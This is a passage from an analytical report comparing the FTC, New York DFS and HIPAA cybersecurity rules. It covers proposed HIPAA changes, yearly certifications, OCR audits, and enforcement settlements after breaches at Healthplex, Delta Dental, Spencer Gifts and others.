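The *Joint Statement of Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips and Christine S. Wilson* (2021) replied that the FTC had no data to show that the old rule was failing or that the new one would work better. Many of the agency's examples came from companies that the Safeguards Rule didn't cover. The rule did cover Equifax, but the commissioners considered it a poor model for a sole proprietor. Even Consumer Reports, which generally supported the amendments, had written that it wasn't clear they would have prevented the lapses at Equifax.

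The dissenters thought it was too early to copy New York. DFS had told the FTC that Part 500 improved security across the industry, but supplied no figures. The dissenters added that New York exempted many more firms from its most expensive requirements and applied some of those requirements only to sensitive data, while the FTC's applied to all customer information.

They also saw a contradiction in the amendments, which require a firm to assess its risks but also specify which precautions it must put first, whatever the assessment finds. In their view, security staff might spend their time on a "check-the-box" exercise instead of fixing the firm's real weaknesses. They also thought small firms would find the cost harder to bear and could lose business to large ones.

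On the evidence, the dissenters had the better argument in 2021. The majority cited experts and a plausible account of one very large breach, but no comparison of firms with and without the listed safeguards. The critics had few numbers either. Only two commenters summarized what they expected to spend, and the FTC found that both estimates had too little detail to check. The Equifax case partly supports each side. The FTC brought it under the flexible rule, so the rule was strong enough to punish poor security, but it hadn't made Equifax fix the problems beforehand.

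### The proposed HIPAA overhaul

In January 2025 HHS proposed to move HIPAA in the same direction. The proposal would abolish the addressable category and make all the specifications mandatory, with limited exceptions. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) lists the other main changes. Organizations would have to update their risk analysis and audit their own compliance at least once a year, improve their backups, and get written proof each year that their contractors had certain technical safeguards in place.

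The table compares the proposal with the rules in force, leaving aside exemptions for small firms.

| | HIPAA now | HIPAA as proposed | FTC | Part 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Encryption** | Addressable | Mandatory, with limited exceptions | Mandatory; approved alternative if infeasible | Mandatory; approved alternative for stored data only, if infeasible |
| **Multi-factor authentication** | Not mentioned | Mandatory | Mandatory, or an approved equivalent | Mandatory, or an approved equivalent that the firm reviews yearly |
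| **Penetration test** | Not mentioned | Yearly | Yearly, unless the firm monitors continuously | Yearly |
| **Scan for known weaknesses** | Not mentioned | Every six months | Every six months, unless the firm monitors continuously | As often as the risk assessment calls for |
| **System inventory** | Not mentioned | Mandatory, with a network map | Mandatory | Mandatory |

HHS presented much of this as a clarification. It said an accurate and thorough risk analysis already requires an inventory, even though the rule doesn't mention one. It also argued that most organizations should already be encrypting their data, because most software now includes encryption and affordable tools exist for the rest. A mandate would spare them the work of analyzing whether they had to encrypt.

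The cost estimate is hard to reconcile with that account. HHS put the cost at about $9 billion in the first year and roughly $6 billion in each of the next four, or about $33 billion in total, according to the security company Coalfire's *The HIPAA Security Rule Update Is Delayed to July 2027*. Some of the money would pay for new duties, such as the yearly audits. Either the rest would pay for things the law already required, and a great many organizations have been breaking the law for years, or HHS now reads more into the 2003 text than most of its readers did.

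The proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments, many from hospitals and other providers worried about cost, disruption and the schedule. A final rule would take effect 60 days after publication, and organizations would then have another 180 days to comply. In December 2025 a coalition of more than 100 health care organizations asked HHS to withdraw the proposal. Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026) reports that the coalition called the proposal burdensome and inconsistent with the Trump administration's policy of deregulation.

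Stannard answered complaints about cost by pointing out that a successful attack can also be expensive, with ransom, repairs, lawsuits and an OCR investigation. That is a fair reason to spend on security, but it doesn't show that this particular list is worth $9 billion in its first year. Russell Teague, a security executive at Fortified Health Security, told TechTarget that nobody could afford the proposal, but also that it contained little that organizations shouldn't already have.

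Makers of electronic health record software complained that part of the proposal was too vague. The proposal would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords that follow "current authoritative source recommendations", without naming any standard or source. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) argues that this would leave organizations unsure which ones to follow and make enforcement uneven. HHS already names NIST publications in its guidance on reporting breaches, so it could do the same here. The association would prefer a set of health care security practices that HHS developed with industry, but HHS last updated the main documents in 2023, so a rule that named them would depend on someone keeping them current.

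The overhaul is not law. The government's 2026 regulatory agenda moved the projected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the project as a "long-term action". HHS has not publicly explained the change, according to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*. Agenda dates don't bind the agency. In March 2026 Stannard said that OCR hadn't decided which of the proposals, if any, to adopt. Davis Wright Tremaine expects OCR to adopt only some, probably the less controversial ones that reduce risk the most. Troutman Pepper Locke also thinks a revised version is the most likely outcome.

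A different HIPAA rule became final in November 2026, and the two are easy to confuse. *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (Alder, 2026) describes changes to the Privacy Rule, which covers the use and disclosure of health information and patients' rights to see their own records. The Security Rule still has its addressable specifications.

### Fixed requirements or free choice

Opponents of fixed requirements warn that they go out of date. Cisco, which sells network equipment and security products, told the FTC that multi-factor authentication was good practice but might not always be. The FTC replied that its definition covers only the principle of requiring two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a fingerprint, and that it would amend the rule if the principle stopped working. That promise is less reassuring because the 2021 revision was the rule's first major one in almost 20 years.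 HHS last changed the Security Rule in 2013.

Flexible rules are supposed to avoid this problem. Phillips and Wilson borrowed the term "self-modernizing" for them, because a duty to take reasonable measures grows to include a safeguard as it gets cheaper, without any amendment. HIPAA's treatment of encryption has tested this idea for more than two decades. On HHS's reading, the duty has grown, and most organizations now have to encrypt. Yet OCR still finds organizations that never considered encryption. A small practice could not have learned from the rule's text that its duty had changed.

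Box-checking is a worry under both fixed and flexible rules. Order Express produced a risk assessment every year, and DFS still found it inadequate. A firm that wants only to satisfy the regulator can do so with a template as easily as with a checklist. But a firm that does the minimum may end up with only a document under a flexible rule, while a fixed rule at least gets it to adopt multi-factor authentication.

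The dissenters' point about contradiction is harder to answer, because a fixed rule makes a firm waste money when its honest assessment finds that a listed safeguard isn't worth its cost. A firm like the clinic, if its true risk was 1%, would lose money on multi-factor authentication. The exceptions wouldn't help much, because any substitute must be about as strong. But a firm that wrote down 1% to avoid the expense when its true risk was 20% would save far more than it spent on authentication, and its customers would be safer too. Regulators can't easily tell the two firms apart in advance. A fixed rule is worth having if enough firms understate their risk, or if the safeguard is cheap enough that honest firms lose little. The FTC didn't estimate how many firms understate their risk or how much honest firms would lose.

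This suggests requiring a few specific safeguards and leaving the rest to the assessment. Whole computer systems are too varied and change too fast to pass Coglianese and Lazer's test for prescribing technology, but logins and stored files come closer, because a stolen password or laptop causes much the same trouble at a clinic as at a lender. Evidence about which safeguards reduce breaches is also relevant to the choice. Fixed intervals are harder to defend. The FTC justified requiring scans every six months partly because they are cheap, but DFS has since warned that AI models are helping attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster. The FTC also requires extra scans when a firm has reason to know that circumstances have changed, and that requirement may now matter more than the six-month minimum.

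How much a rule leaves to the firm can also depend on how closely the regulator watches. Some commenters asked the FTC why it required encryption of stored data when the guidelines for banks did not. The FTC answered that bank examiners visit regularly and can judge each bank's security. The FTC has no power to examine every firm it covers, so its rule has to make sense to a firm that never speaks to the agency. HIPAA and the DFS rule do not fit this reasoning. HIPAA is the least specific of the three, although OCR usually gets involved only after a complaint or a breach, while DFS examines its firms and has still written some of the most detailed requirements.

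## Who signs for the program and who checks it

Each of the three rules requires a firm to put someone in charge of its security program. Under HIPAA that person is the security official, who develops the organization's security policies and sees that staff carry them out. The official doesn't have to report to a board or file anything with OCR each year. The FTC and DFS define the job more fully, and DFS requires two people at each firm to sign a yearly statement about whether the firm complied.

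### Officers and boards

A firm's chief information security officer under New York's Part 500, or its Qualified Individual under the FTC's rule, may be an outside contractor, but the firm keeps the legal responsibility. According to the FTC's guide for businesses, a lender that hires a contractor must assign a senior employee to supervise the contractor, and the contractor must keep a security program that protects the lender. Part 500 sets the same conditions.

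Both officers must report to the board in writing at least once a year. The FTC requires the report to give an overall assessment of whether the firm is following its own program and to cover matters such as test results, vendors, security incidents and how management responded to them, and recommended changes. The New York report covers similar matters, and since 2023 it must include plans for fixing any material inadequacies. A New York officer must also report important news, such as a serious break-in, without waiting for the yearly report.

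The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) gave boards their own duties in its 2023 amendment. Directors must understand enough about cybersecurity to oversee it, though they may rely on advisers. They must regularly review management's reports and confirm that management has committed enough resources to the program. This last duty may be the most useful, because a security officer can report a weakness but usually needs someone else's approval to pay for the repair. A board that refuses to fund multi-factor authentication must now be able to justify a budget without it. When DFS sets a penalty, it also considers how much the board took part in the violation.

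In a firm without a board, the report goes to the senior officer responsible for the security program, who may be too involved in the program to judge it. Firms don't have to send the report to either agency, so a regulator usually sees it only if it asks.

### New York's yearly filing

Firms under Part 500 must file a statement with DFS by April 15 about the previous calendar year. The small-firm exemption doesn't cover this duty, so a ten-person insurance broker has to file too. Under the amended regulation, the process works like this:

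1. The firm compares its conduct during the year with each section that applies to it. It needs enough data and documents to "accurately determine and demonstrate" compliance, including material from staff and outside vendors where necessary.
2. If it materially complied, it files a certification.
3. If it didn't, it files an acknowledgment of noncompliance. This must list every section that the firm materially failed to meet and describe the failure. It must also give a timetable for repairs or confirm that the firm has finished them.
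4. The firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer sign the filing. If the firm has no such officer, the senior officer responsible for the security program signs instead.
5. The firm keeps the supporting records for five years. They must show which areas needed material improvement and what the firm has done or plans to do about them. DFS doesn't receive these records with the filing but can demand them.

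Part 500 doesn't define material compliance. Before the 2023 amendment, a firm had to certify that it was "in compliance", so strictly, one overdue training session ruled out certifying. The amendment added the word "materially", so a firm can now certify despite trivial lapses, but it has to decide which lapses are trivial. Other parts of the regulation limit that choice. An acknowledgment must name individual sections, which suggests that a firm can't certify if it has a material failure under even one of them. Even a short gap can matter, because a material failure that lasts 24 hours counts as a violation.

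Suppose an insurer discovers in September that staff have been able to open its claims system with only a password since March, and it fixes the login in October. By the following April it complies with every section. But the filing covers the whole previous year, and an acknowledgment can confirm finished repairs, so DFS evidently expects firms to report gaps they have already fixed. The insurer should file an acknowledgment unless it can defend treating seven months without multi-factor authentication on claims data as immaterial.

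Firms may be reluctant to file an acknowledgment, because it gives DFS a signed list of violations and the regulation doesn't guarantee leniency. A certification attracts less attention at first. But if DFS later learns of the violations, it can count false or misleading information against the firm when it sets the penalty, while good faith counts in the firm's favor. The regulation sets no separate penalty for the two people who sign.

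### Healthplex: four improper certifications

In August 2025 DFS announced a $2 million settlement with Healthplex, a company that manages dental insurance. The violations included the company's own certifications.

According to *You've Got Mail* (Charfoos, Reed and colleagues, 2025), the case began in 2021, when Healthplex moved its employees' email to Office 365, Microsoft's online service, and failed to turn on multi-factor authentication for anyone who opened it in a web browser. It had used multi-factor authentication on its old email system, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An employee received a message asking for login details to view a fax, and supplied them. The attacker could then read more than 100,000 emails, which contained health data and other private information about tens of thousands of people. Healthplex discovered the break-in in November 2021 but did not report it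 to DFS until April 2022, although Part 500 allows only 72 hours for reporting.

DFS found that Healthplex had broken the rules on multi-factor authentication, disposing of old data, and reporting the incident. Healthplex had also certified its compliance on time for each calendar year from 2018 through 2021, but DFS considered these certifications improper because of the other violations, according to The National Law Review's *NYDFS Settles With Healthplex for $2 Million Over Inadequate Cybersecurity Measures* (2025).

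The email move can explain only the 2021 certification. The most likely problem with the three earlier ones is that Healthplex had no policy for deleting old email. An outsider would have had trouble spotting that gap in 2019, and it did no visible harm until someone broke into the mailbox. The 2021 certification is harder to excuse because it covered the whole year, so Healthplex could not have filed it before January 2022. By then, the company had known about the break-in for at least a month.

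"Improper" covers an honest mistake as well as a lie. As with Order Express, DFS charged the company a second time for gaps that were already violations, but the extra charge is easier to justify here. Poor security exposes customers to harm, and certifying it as compliant also misleads the regulator that might have stepped in.

The newer wording would probably not have protected Healthplex, because securing a mailbox full of health records with a single password is hard to call an immaterial lapse. But the company could now file an acknowledgment, an option the earlier text didn't provide.

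Besides paying the penalty, Healthplex had to hire an outside auditor, with DFS's approval, to examine its multi-factor authentication and report the findings to DFS. The audit didn't have to cover data retention or how the company had prepared its certifications. According to *NYDFS Secures $2 Million Cybersecurity Settlement with Healthplex, Inc* (2025), New York had already brought a case in 2023 over the same breach, in which it also criticized the missing multi-factor authentication.

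### Examinations and independent audits

DFS can examine a firm without waiting for a breach. The firm must produce any document about its security program on request, including the records behind its yearly filings. If the firm doesn't fix something an examiner told it to fix, DFS can consider that when setting a later penalty. An examination uncovered violations at Residential Mortgage Services. But Healthplex had filed three of its improper certifications before the attack, and the investigation that led to its settlement came afterward.

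Class A companies, the largest firms, must also arrange independent audits of their security programs. The firm's own employees can count as independent auditors, as long as its owners, managers and other staff don't influence their decisions. The firm designs the audits from its own risk assessment, so the auditors could also miss a system that the assessment overlooked. Part 500 doesn't say how often these audits must happen, and firms don't have to file the results, although DFS can ask to see them.

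Firms under the FTC's Safeguards Rule don't file a yearly statement, and the agency doesn't routinely examine them. The FTC may never learn how a firm runs its program unless the firm reports a breach. The main regular check is a yearly report to the board, and the people who write and read it all answer to the firm.

### OCR's audits of 2016 and 2017

In 2009 Congress required HHS to periodically audit organizations for compliance with HIPAA, even without a complaint. HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) began with a pilot that sent auditors to 115 organizations. Its second round, in 2016 and 2017, is more informative about written risk assessments because OCR chose the organizations largely at random and published their scores.

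The *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020), from the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR), describes how the office chose organizations to audit. OCR grouped health care providers, health plans and clearinghouses by type, taking account of size, location and ownership, and drew names at random from each group. It checked whether any were already under OCR investigation. The final sample had 166 organizations, including 150 providers, most of them individual practitioners, pharmacies or hospitals. Each organization sent OCR a list of its contractors, and OCR drew 41 contractors at random from the combined list. It then randomly assigned 63 of the 166 organizations to a security audit and the rest to an audit on privacy and breach notices. All 41 contractors got a security audit.

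OCR conducted these desk audits without site visits. Each organization had 10 business days to upload its documents through a secure website. OCR asked for current and earlier versions of the risk analysis, the policies for producing them, and evidence that the organization used the results and kept them up to date. It also asked for evidence of risk management, the duty to reduce the risks identified in the analysis. Each organization could comment on draft findings before OCR completed its report.

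OCR rated each organization on each duty from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (no evidence of a serious attempt). A 2 meant the organization substantially met the criteria, a 3 meant minimal efforts, and a 4 meant negligible efforts, such as policies copied from a trade association's template.

| Rating | Risk analysis: providers, plans and clearinghouses | Risk analysis: contractors | Risk management: providers, plans and clearinghouses | Risk management: contractors |
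|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **2** | 9 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| **3** | 20 | 16 | 15 | 8 |
| **4** | 21 | 12 | 28 | 21 |
| **5** | 13 | 6 | 16 | 7 |
| **Total audited** | 63 | 41 | 63 | 41 |
| **Share rated 1 or 2** | 14% | 17% | 6% | 12% |

Some organizations sent documents that had nothing to do with risk, such as a description of a patient's prescription coverage or a sign-off sheet for a code of conduct. Others sent template manuals with no sign that they had adapted or used them. Many had hired outside companies to do the analysis, but those companies' work was often inadequate too. Some had done an analysis for a Medicare and Medicaid program that promotes electronic records, but it covered only the data in their certified record systems.

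Risk management scored even worse, partly because it depends on the analysis. But some organizations had identified risks and done nothing about them, and others had planned to encrypt their data and never did.

The sample had only 63 organizations. If it was a simple random sample, the true pass rate for risk analysis could be between about 8% and 25%, so about three-quarters or more would fail.

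Desk auditors also judge documents, so a clinic with good security and poor records would score badly. Of the 56 organizations that responded to the draft findings on risk analysis, 20 said they had misunderstood either the law or OCR's request. Some of them may have had better evidence than they sent. But OCR had found the same weaknesses in its pilot and its investigations, so confusion about the request is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

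### The inspector general's review

In November 2024 the health department's inspector general criticized these audits in *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2024). The audits had covered only 8 of the 180 requirements in OCR's published protocol for the HIPAA rules. Only two of the eight, risk analysis and risk management, came from the Security Rule. OCR checked none of the physical or technical safeguards, so a hospital could pass without showing how it controlled logins or who could enter its server room.

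OCR made this choice because the pilot had shown that organizations struggled with those two duties. It had also planned a smaller number of broad on-site audits but completed only the desk audits. The narrow scope was defensible if the aim was to learn how the industry was doing.

The lack of follow-up is harder to defend. OCR neither required the audited organizations to fix the problems it found nor checked whether they had. It identified serious problems at more than 70 organizations but opened further reviews of only three, one of them about security.

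OCR accepted three of the inspector general's four recommendations. It agreed to extend its audits to physical and technical safeguards if it got the money, to set criteria for when an audit should lead to a fuller review, and to measure whether audits improved security. It rejected the fourth, which was to make sure organizations corrected deficiencies promptly. OCR argued that an organization could choose to pay a civil penalty instead of agreeing to fix the problems, and that it lacked the staff and money to pursue every case. It also described the audits as voluntary and said organizations might refuse to take part if they had to fix what the auditors found. It had asked Congress for the power to seek court orders.

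The inspector general replied that a penalty doesn't release an organization from its duty to comply. A hospital that pays the penalty and changes nothing is indeed still breaking the rule. But that duty is of limited use to patients if OCR can't order repairs and doesn't have the staff to bring a second case. Voluntary audits are also a weak check, because the organizations with the worst security have the most reason to decline them.

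The HHS Office of Inspector General now lists the three accepted recommendations as implemented. It closed the recommendation on correcting deficiencies on July 15, 2026, although OCR still had not carried it out.

OCR prepared a 41-question survey for the organizations it had audited in 2016 and 2017 to measure the audits' effect. It promised not to use the answers for enforcement, which should encourage candor. But the survey relies on organizations' own accounts of changes they made years earlier.

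### Audits since 2017

OCR then stopped auditing for about seven years, and its accounts conflict on when it resumed. According to HHS, OCR has begun a 2024–2025 round that will review 50 organizations on the parts of the Security Rule most relevant to hacking and ransomware. Tim Noonan, a deputy director, said the round started in December 2024, according to The HIPAA Journal's *OCR's Third Phase of HIPAA Compliance Audits Underway*. But OCR wrote in its *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule* compliance for 2024 that it started no audits that year because it lacked the money. One possible explanation is that OCR announced the round in December and began the individual audits in 2025. It has promised to publish its findings after the round ends.

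The current round covers fifty organizations, or about one in 36,000 of those subject to HIPAA. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *OCR Enforcement Activity* cites OCR's estimate that HIPAA applies to 822,600 providers, plans and clearinghouses and to 1,000,000 contractors. OCR completed 1,370 investigations of complaints in 2024, so an organization is much more likely to hear from OCR because a patient complained than because of the current round.

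In May 2026 HHS created a separate division for health privacy and cybersecurity within OCR, with its own senior leadership, according to The National Law Review's *HHS Restructuring and New Enforcement Signal Increased Focus on Privacy, Security* (2026). Specialized staff could improve audits, but the obstacle OCR cited was a lack of money.

### What a signature adds

HIPAA has no yearly certification, and most of the organizations that OCR audited for security failed. Requiring a signature might not have helped, because some had misunderstood the rule and their executives could have certified compliance in good faith. New York's requirement to gather evidence before certifying is more likely to catch such mistakes, because a chief executive who asks to see the risk assessment may discover that there isn't one.

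If a firm already knows about a gap, the signature works as a threat whose strength depends on the chance that DFS finds out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an insurer could close a gap for $300,000, and that a false certification would add $1 million to its penalty if DFS discovered it. With a 5% chance of discovery, the false certification adds $50,000 to the expected cost of leaving the gap open, much less than the repair. With a 30% chance, it adds $300,000, as much as the repair. A signature is therefore a poor substitute for inspection, because it raises the penalty for getting caught without making discovery more likely. The signers may be more cautious than this arithmetic suggests, since their own names and careers are at stake.

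Acknowledgments can help DFS before a breach, because examiners can use them to decide where to look. Certifications are mostly useful afterward, when DFS can compare them with what it finds, as it did with Healthplex. DFS could make more use of certifications by choosing some at random each year and asking for the supporting records, which firms already have to keep for five years. OCR's desk audits showed that reading the documents is enough to expose a missing or copied risk assessment.

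## Enforcement after a breach

Most enforcement begins with a report from the firm itself, because OCR audits few organizations and the FTC doesn't routinely examine firms.

The regulator then asks for the risk assessment, policies and records that the firm had before the attack, compares them with the rule, and lists the duties it thinks the firm failed to meet. Most firms settle. DFS uses consent orders, and OCR uses resolution agreements, in which the organization normally admits no liability but accepts a corrective action plan that sets deadlines for repairs and provides for monitoring. If OCR can't reach a satisfactory settlement, it may impose a civil penalty, according to HHS's *Resolution Agreements*.

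### Notice to the regulator

All three rules require firms to report promptly, but the maximum time allowed ranges from three days to two months. Mondaq's *Delayed Notification Of Cyberattacks May Trigger HIPAA Breach Notification Rule* explains the HIPAA deadline, and *Cyber Enforcement Hits Hard*, from the law firm Wiley, explains New York's. The FTC's rule had no notice requirement until May 2024, when the 2023 amendment took effect.

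| | HIPAA | FTC Safeguards Rule | Part 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadline** | 60 days | 30 days | 72 hours |
| **Clock starts when** | The organization discovers the breach | The firm discovers the event | The firm determines that an incident has occurred |
| **Threshold** | 500 or more people; smaller breaches go in a yearly report | Unencrypted information of 500 or more consumers | No minimum number of people. The firm must have to notify another government or supervisory body, face likely material harm to its operations, or find ransomware in a material part of its systems |
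| **Notice to the people affected** | Also within 60 days | Left to other laws | Left to other laws |

Part 500 also gives a firm 24 hours to tell DFS that it has paid a ransom, and 30 days to explain why.

Firms often count HIPAA's 60-day deadline for reporting a breach from the wrong date. OSF HealthCare, a hospital system in Illinois and Michigan, discovered ransomware on April 23, 2021. Its investigators concluded on August 24 that the attackers had stolen the health information of 53,907 people, and OSF notified those people and HHS on October 1. That was 38 days after the investigators' conclusion but 161 days after OSF found the ransomware, and HHS's Office for Civil Rights counts from discovery. Because ransomware is presumed to be a breach under HIPAA, an organization should report what it knows by day 60 and add details later.

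Two Delta Dental companies made a similar mistake under Part 500. On June 1, 2023, an affiliate received an alert about suspicious activity in MOVEit, a file-transfer program the companies used. By July 6 the companies had evidence that intruders had accessed files on their server, according to Willkie's *NYDFS reaches $2.25 million cybersecurity settlement with Delta Dental* (2026). A forensic review confirmed on November 27 that the intruders had copied about 60,000 files. The companies notified DFS on December 15. The deadline in Part 500 runs from the firm's own determination, which leaves some room to dispute the start date, but this notice was late even counting from November 27.

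Some firms never report a breach. MMG Fusion, a Maryland software company that held patient data for health care providers, didn't tell them about a December 2020 break-in. OCR received a complaint about it in January 2023, according to Saul Ewing's *HIPAA Business Associate Settles with HHS OCR Following Alleged PHI Breach*.

### A typical case: the Spencer Gifts health plan

Spencer Gifts is a retail chain, but HIPAA covers its employee health plan. After employees complained that they couldn't connect to the company's private network, the company discovered that an intruder had installed ransomware in November 2021, encrypting servers that held the plan's records. The health plan reported the breach on January 24, 2022, and it potentially affected 10,023 people.

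In June 2026, almost four and a half years after the report, OCR announced that the health plan had paid $450,000 and accepted two years of monitoring. OCR found that before the attack, the plan hadn't done an accurate and thorough risk analysis and lacked reasonable policies for complying with HIPAA. OCR did not say in the announcement how the intruder got in, or whether a better analysis would have exposed the weakness.

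Under the corrective action plan, Spencer Gifts must find everywhere it holds health information and assess the risks there. HHS oversees the method and receives the results, according to Mondaq's *Should HIPAA Compliance Be On Your 2027 Roadmap*. The company must also write procedures for reviewing audit logs, controlling access, blocking malicious software and keeping backups. New employees need HIPAA training within 30 days, and nobody may use health information before completing it.

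OCR's other recent plans are similar. Sidley's *Risk Analysis in the Crosshairs* describes their main steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. The organization sends OCR the scope and method of its risk analysis.
2. OCR reviews them and can ask for revisions until it approves.
3. The organization does the analysis and writes a plan for reducing the risks it finds.
4. It updates its policies to match.
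5. It reassesses its risks every year.

A hospital under a corrective action plan needs OCR's approval for its risk analysis, while other hospitals choose their own method and OCR may never see the result. Some plans also require measures that the HIPAA rule doesn't mention. Consociate Health, which administers employee health plans, must include vulnerability scans and penetration tests in its analysis. HHS has proposed requiring both of every organization subject to the rule, as part of an overhaul that has stalled. OCR is therefore already obtaining parts of the overhaul through settlements, but only from the few organizations that have to sign one.

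### OCR's Risk Analysis Initiative

OCR began its Risk Analysis Initiative in October 2024. Melanie Fontes Rainer, then OCR's director, said it was meant to complete more investigations and draw attention to the risk analysis requirement, Hansen reported for the news site MeriTalk. OCR had long penalized organizations for poor risk analyses, so the initiative changed OCR's priorities, not the law. The first case was against the Bryan County Ambulance Authority in Oklahoma, which reported a ransomware attack in May 2022 and agreed to pay $90,000, according to the law firm Hunton.

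OCR's Risk Analysis Initiative started under the Biden administration and continued under Trump, according to Healthcare Innovation's *In Breach Settlements, OCR Continues to Call Out Weak Risk Analyses*. But its pace has been uneven. McDonald Hopkins' *OCR announces 11th and 12th Risk Analysis Initiative enforcement actions* counts 16 OCR agreements from January to August 2025, then a six-month gap. The 11th action under the initiative came in February 2026, and the 14th, against the Spencer Gifts plan, followed in June.

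The official count omits some similar cases. On April 23, 2026, OCR announced four ransomware settlements and cited an inadequate risk analysis in each, but the count rose only from 12 to 13. In July, HHS announced the OSF settlement without numbering it under the initiative, although OCR had found the same failure.

The table compares the initiative's first case with ten settlements from 2026. Most of the figures come from HHS announcements, including those on the four April cases (HHS) and on Top of the World Ranch, an addiction treatment center in Illinois (HHS, 2026). *Ransomware Fallout* (Fisher, 2026) describes the Lehigh Valley settlement, and teiss' *Lehigh Valley Health Network to pay $65 million in landmark ransomware settlement* gives the number of people affected. Legal 500's *OCR Settles HIPAA Security Rule Violations For $700K* (2026) is the source for the most recent case,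 against a genetic-testing company.

| Organization | Settlement announced | People affected | Payment | Payment per person | Years from report to settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bryan County Ambulance** | October 2024 | 14,273 | $90,000 | $6.31 | 2.4 |
| **Top of the World Ranch** | February 2026 | 1,980 | $103,000 | $52.02 | 2.9 |
| **MMG Fusion** | March 2026 | 15 million | $10,000 | Under $0.01 | 3.1 (from complaint) |
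| **Axia Women's Health** | April 2026 | 37,989 | $320,000 | $8.42 | 5.3 |
| **Assured Imaging** | April 2026 | 244,813 | $375,000 | $1.53 | 5.9 |
| **Consociate Health** | April 2026 | 136,539 | $225,000 | $1.65 | 4.4 |
| **Star Group health plan** | April 2026 | 9,316 | $245,000 | $26.30 | 4.5 |
| **Spencer Gifts health plan** | June 2026 | 10,023 | $450,000 | $44.90 | 4.4 |
| **OSF HealthCare** | July 2026 | 53,907 | $552,250 | $10.24 | 4.8 |
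| **Lehigh Valley Health Network** | October 2026 | About 134,000 | $800,000 | About $6 | 3.5 |
| **Genetic-testing company** | November 2026 | 225,370 | $700,000 | $3.11 | About 6.7 |

The number of people affected explains little about the payment. MMG Fusion had by far the largest breach but paid the least, apparently because of its poor finances, according to Saul Ewing. OCR may have had good reason not to bankrupt a company that had problems to fix. Still, a small firm that holds millions of records could conclude that it has little to fear from a fine. MMG did get a three-year corrective action plan, which is longer than most, and it has to adopt 11 specific policies.

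All 11 organizations together paid about $3.9 million. DFS collected more than that from just Delta Dental and Healthplex.

Private lawsuits can also cost far more than an OCR settlement. Attackers stole clinical photographs of patients from Lehigh Valley, a Pennsylvania health network, and posted them online when the network didn't pay the ransom quickly enough. The network settled a class action in 2024 with a $65 million fund, about 80 times what OCR obtained two years later. Fisher, a health care lawyer, calls OCR's penalty relatively light. He asks how the agency chose the amount and why it took so long, and expects outsiders will never fully know.

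The median time in the table from report to settlement is 4.4 years. HIPAA's enforcement rules give OCR six years from a violation to begin a penalty case. This may be why Assured Imaging's settlement came just under six years after its report.

In 2026 OCR extended the initiative to cover whether organizations had reduced the risks they found, according to Tech for Senior Living's *Why Is OCR Enforcing HIPAA Again in 2026?* (2026). According to Mintz's *OCR Video Emphasizes Ongoing Risk Management Under the HIPAA Security Rule*, OCR explained in an April video that it doesn't accept policies alone and wants evidence that an organization put its safeguards in place, such as a repair schedule, meeting notes, a manager's approval, screenshots of system settings, or audit logs. OCR cited organizations that had known about a weakness for years and acted only after a breach, and one that allowed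 four-character passwords.

An organization that knows about a risk and does not address it may be guilty of "willful neglect", the most serious category of HIPAA violation. If it does not correct the problem within 30 days, it can face large penalties for each day and each violation.

This part of the initiative has yet to affect many outcomes. Mintz says that several recent settlements mention unaddressed risks, but the published findings in the ten 2026 cases above mostly concern the earlier step of risk analysis, and none include a failure to reduce known risks. If a hospital never did a proper risk analysis, OCR will have trouble proving that it ignored the results.

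### New York: eight auto insurers and Delta Dental

In October 2025 DFS announced $19 million in penalties against eight auto insurers. Thieves had used the insurers' online quoting tools to obtain people's driver's license numbers and dates of birth. Such tools often look up a driver's details in outside databases so the customer doesn't have to type them. If the tool displays those details or sends them to the visitor's browser, a thief can enter someone else's name and address and collect the rest. DFS had warned insurers in February 2021 about thefts from quoting websites.

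DFS attributed the thefts to inadequate cybersecurity controls. Wiley lists other failures that often increase DFS penalties, including missed penetration tests and vulnerability scans, weak executive oversight, and improper certifications. An insurer that lists only its own customer databases in a risk assessment could also easily overlook a quoting tool, a public web page that retrieves data about people who have never been its customers.

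Delta Dental settled for $2.25 million in April 2026. DFS found three gaps in its written program, besides the late notice:

- It had no adequate policy on how long to keep personal information and how to dispose of it securely (section 500.13).
- It had no written incident response policy (section 500.3).
- Its policies didn't adequately cover its duty to report incidents to regulators (section 500.16).

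Delta Dental could hardly have prevented the intrusion by installing updates faster, because the intruders copied the files between May 28 and May 30, 2023, and the maker of MOVEit didn't disclose the flaw until June 1. The affiliate removed the malicious files and fixed the flaw that same day, and DFS acknowledged the prompt investigation. But the violations concerned matters within the companies' control. With a disposal policy, they might have had fewer files on the server, and with a response policy that included the 72-hour deadline, they might have notified DFS in July.

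An organization that complies with HIPAA can still violate Part 500 by keeping data too long. Crowell & Moring's *NYDFS Ramps Up Health Care Cybersecurity Enforcement With $2.25 Million Settlement* (2026) points out that HIPAA focuses on limiting who can see data, while New York also requires firms to delete what they no longer need. DFS judged both Delta Dental and Healthplex under Part 500 as it stood before the November 2023 amendments, so neither case tests the stricter requirements.

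DFS is only somewhat faster than OCR. It settled with Delta Dental 28 months after the notice and with Healthplex after more than three years. The Order Express settlement came almost four years after the attack.

### The FTC: Equifax and Illuminate

Equifax had a written policy that covered the flaw that led to its 2017 breach, but didn't follow it. On March 8, 2017, the federal government warned companies about a critical flaw in Apache Struts, software that Equifax used on a website where consumers could dispute errors in their credit reports. The next day, Equifax's security team emailed more than 400 employees and told them to install the fix within 48 hours, as company policy required for critical flaws. Nobody made sure that the fix was installed on the dispute website.

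Equifax also had an earlier warning that it wasn't following its patching rules. According to a later Senate investigation, a 2015 internal audit had found thousands of known flaws that the company had not fixed on schedule.

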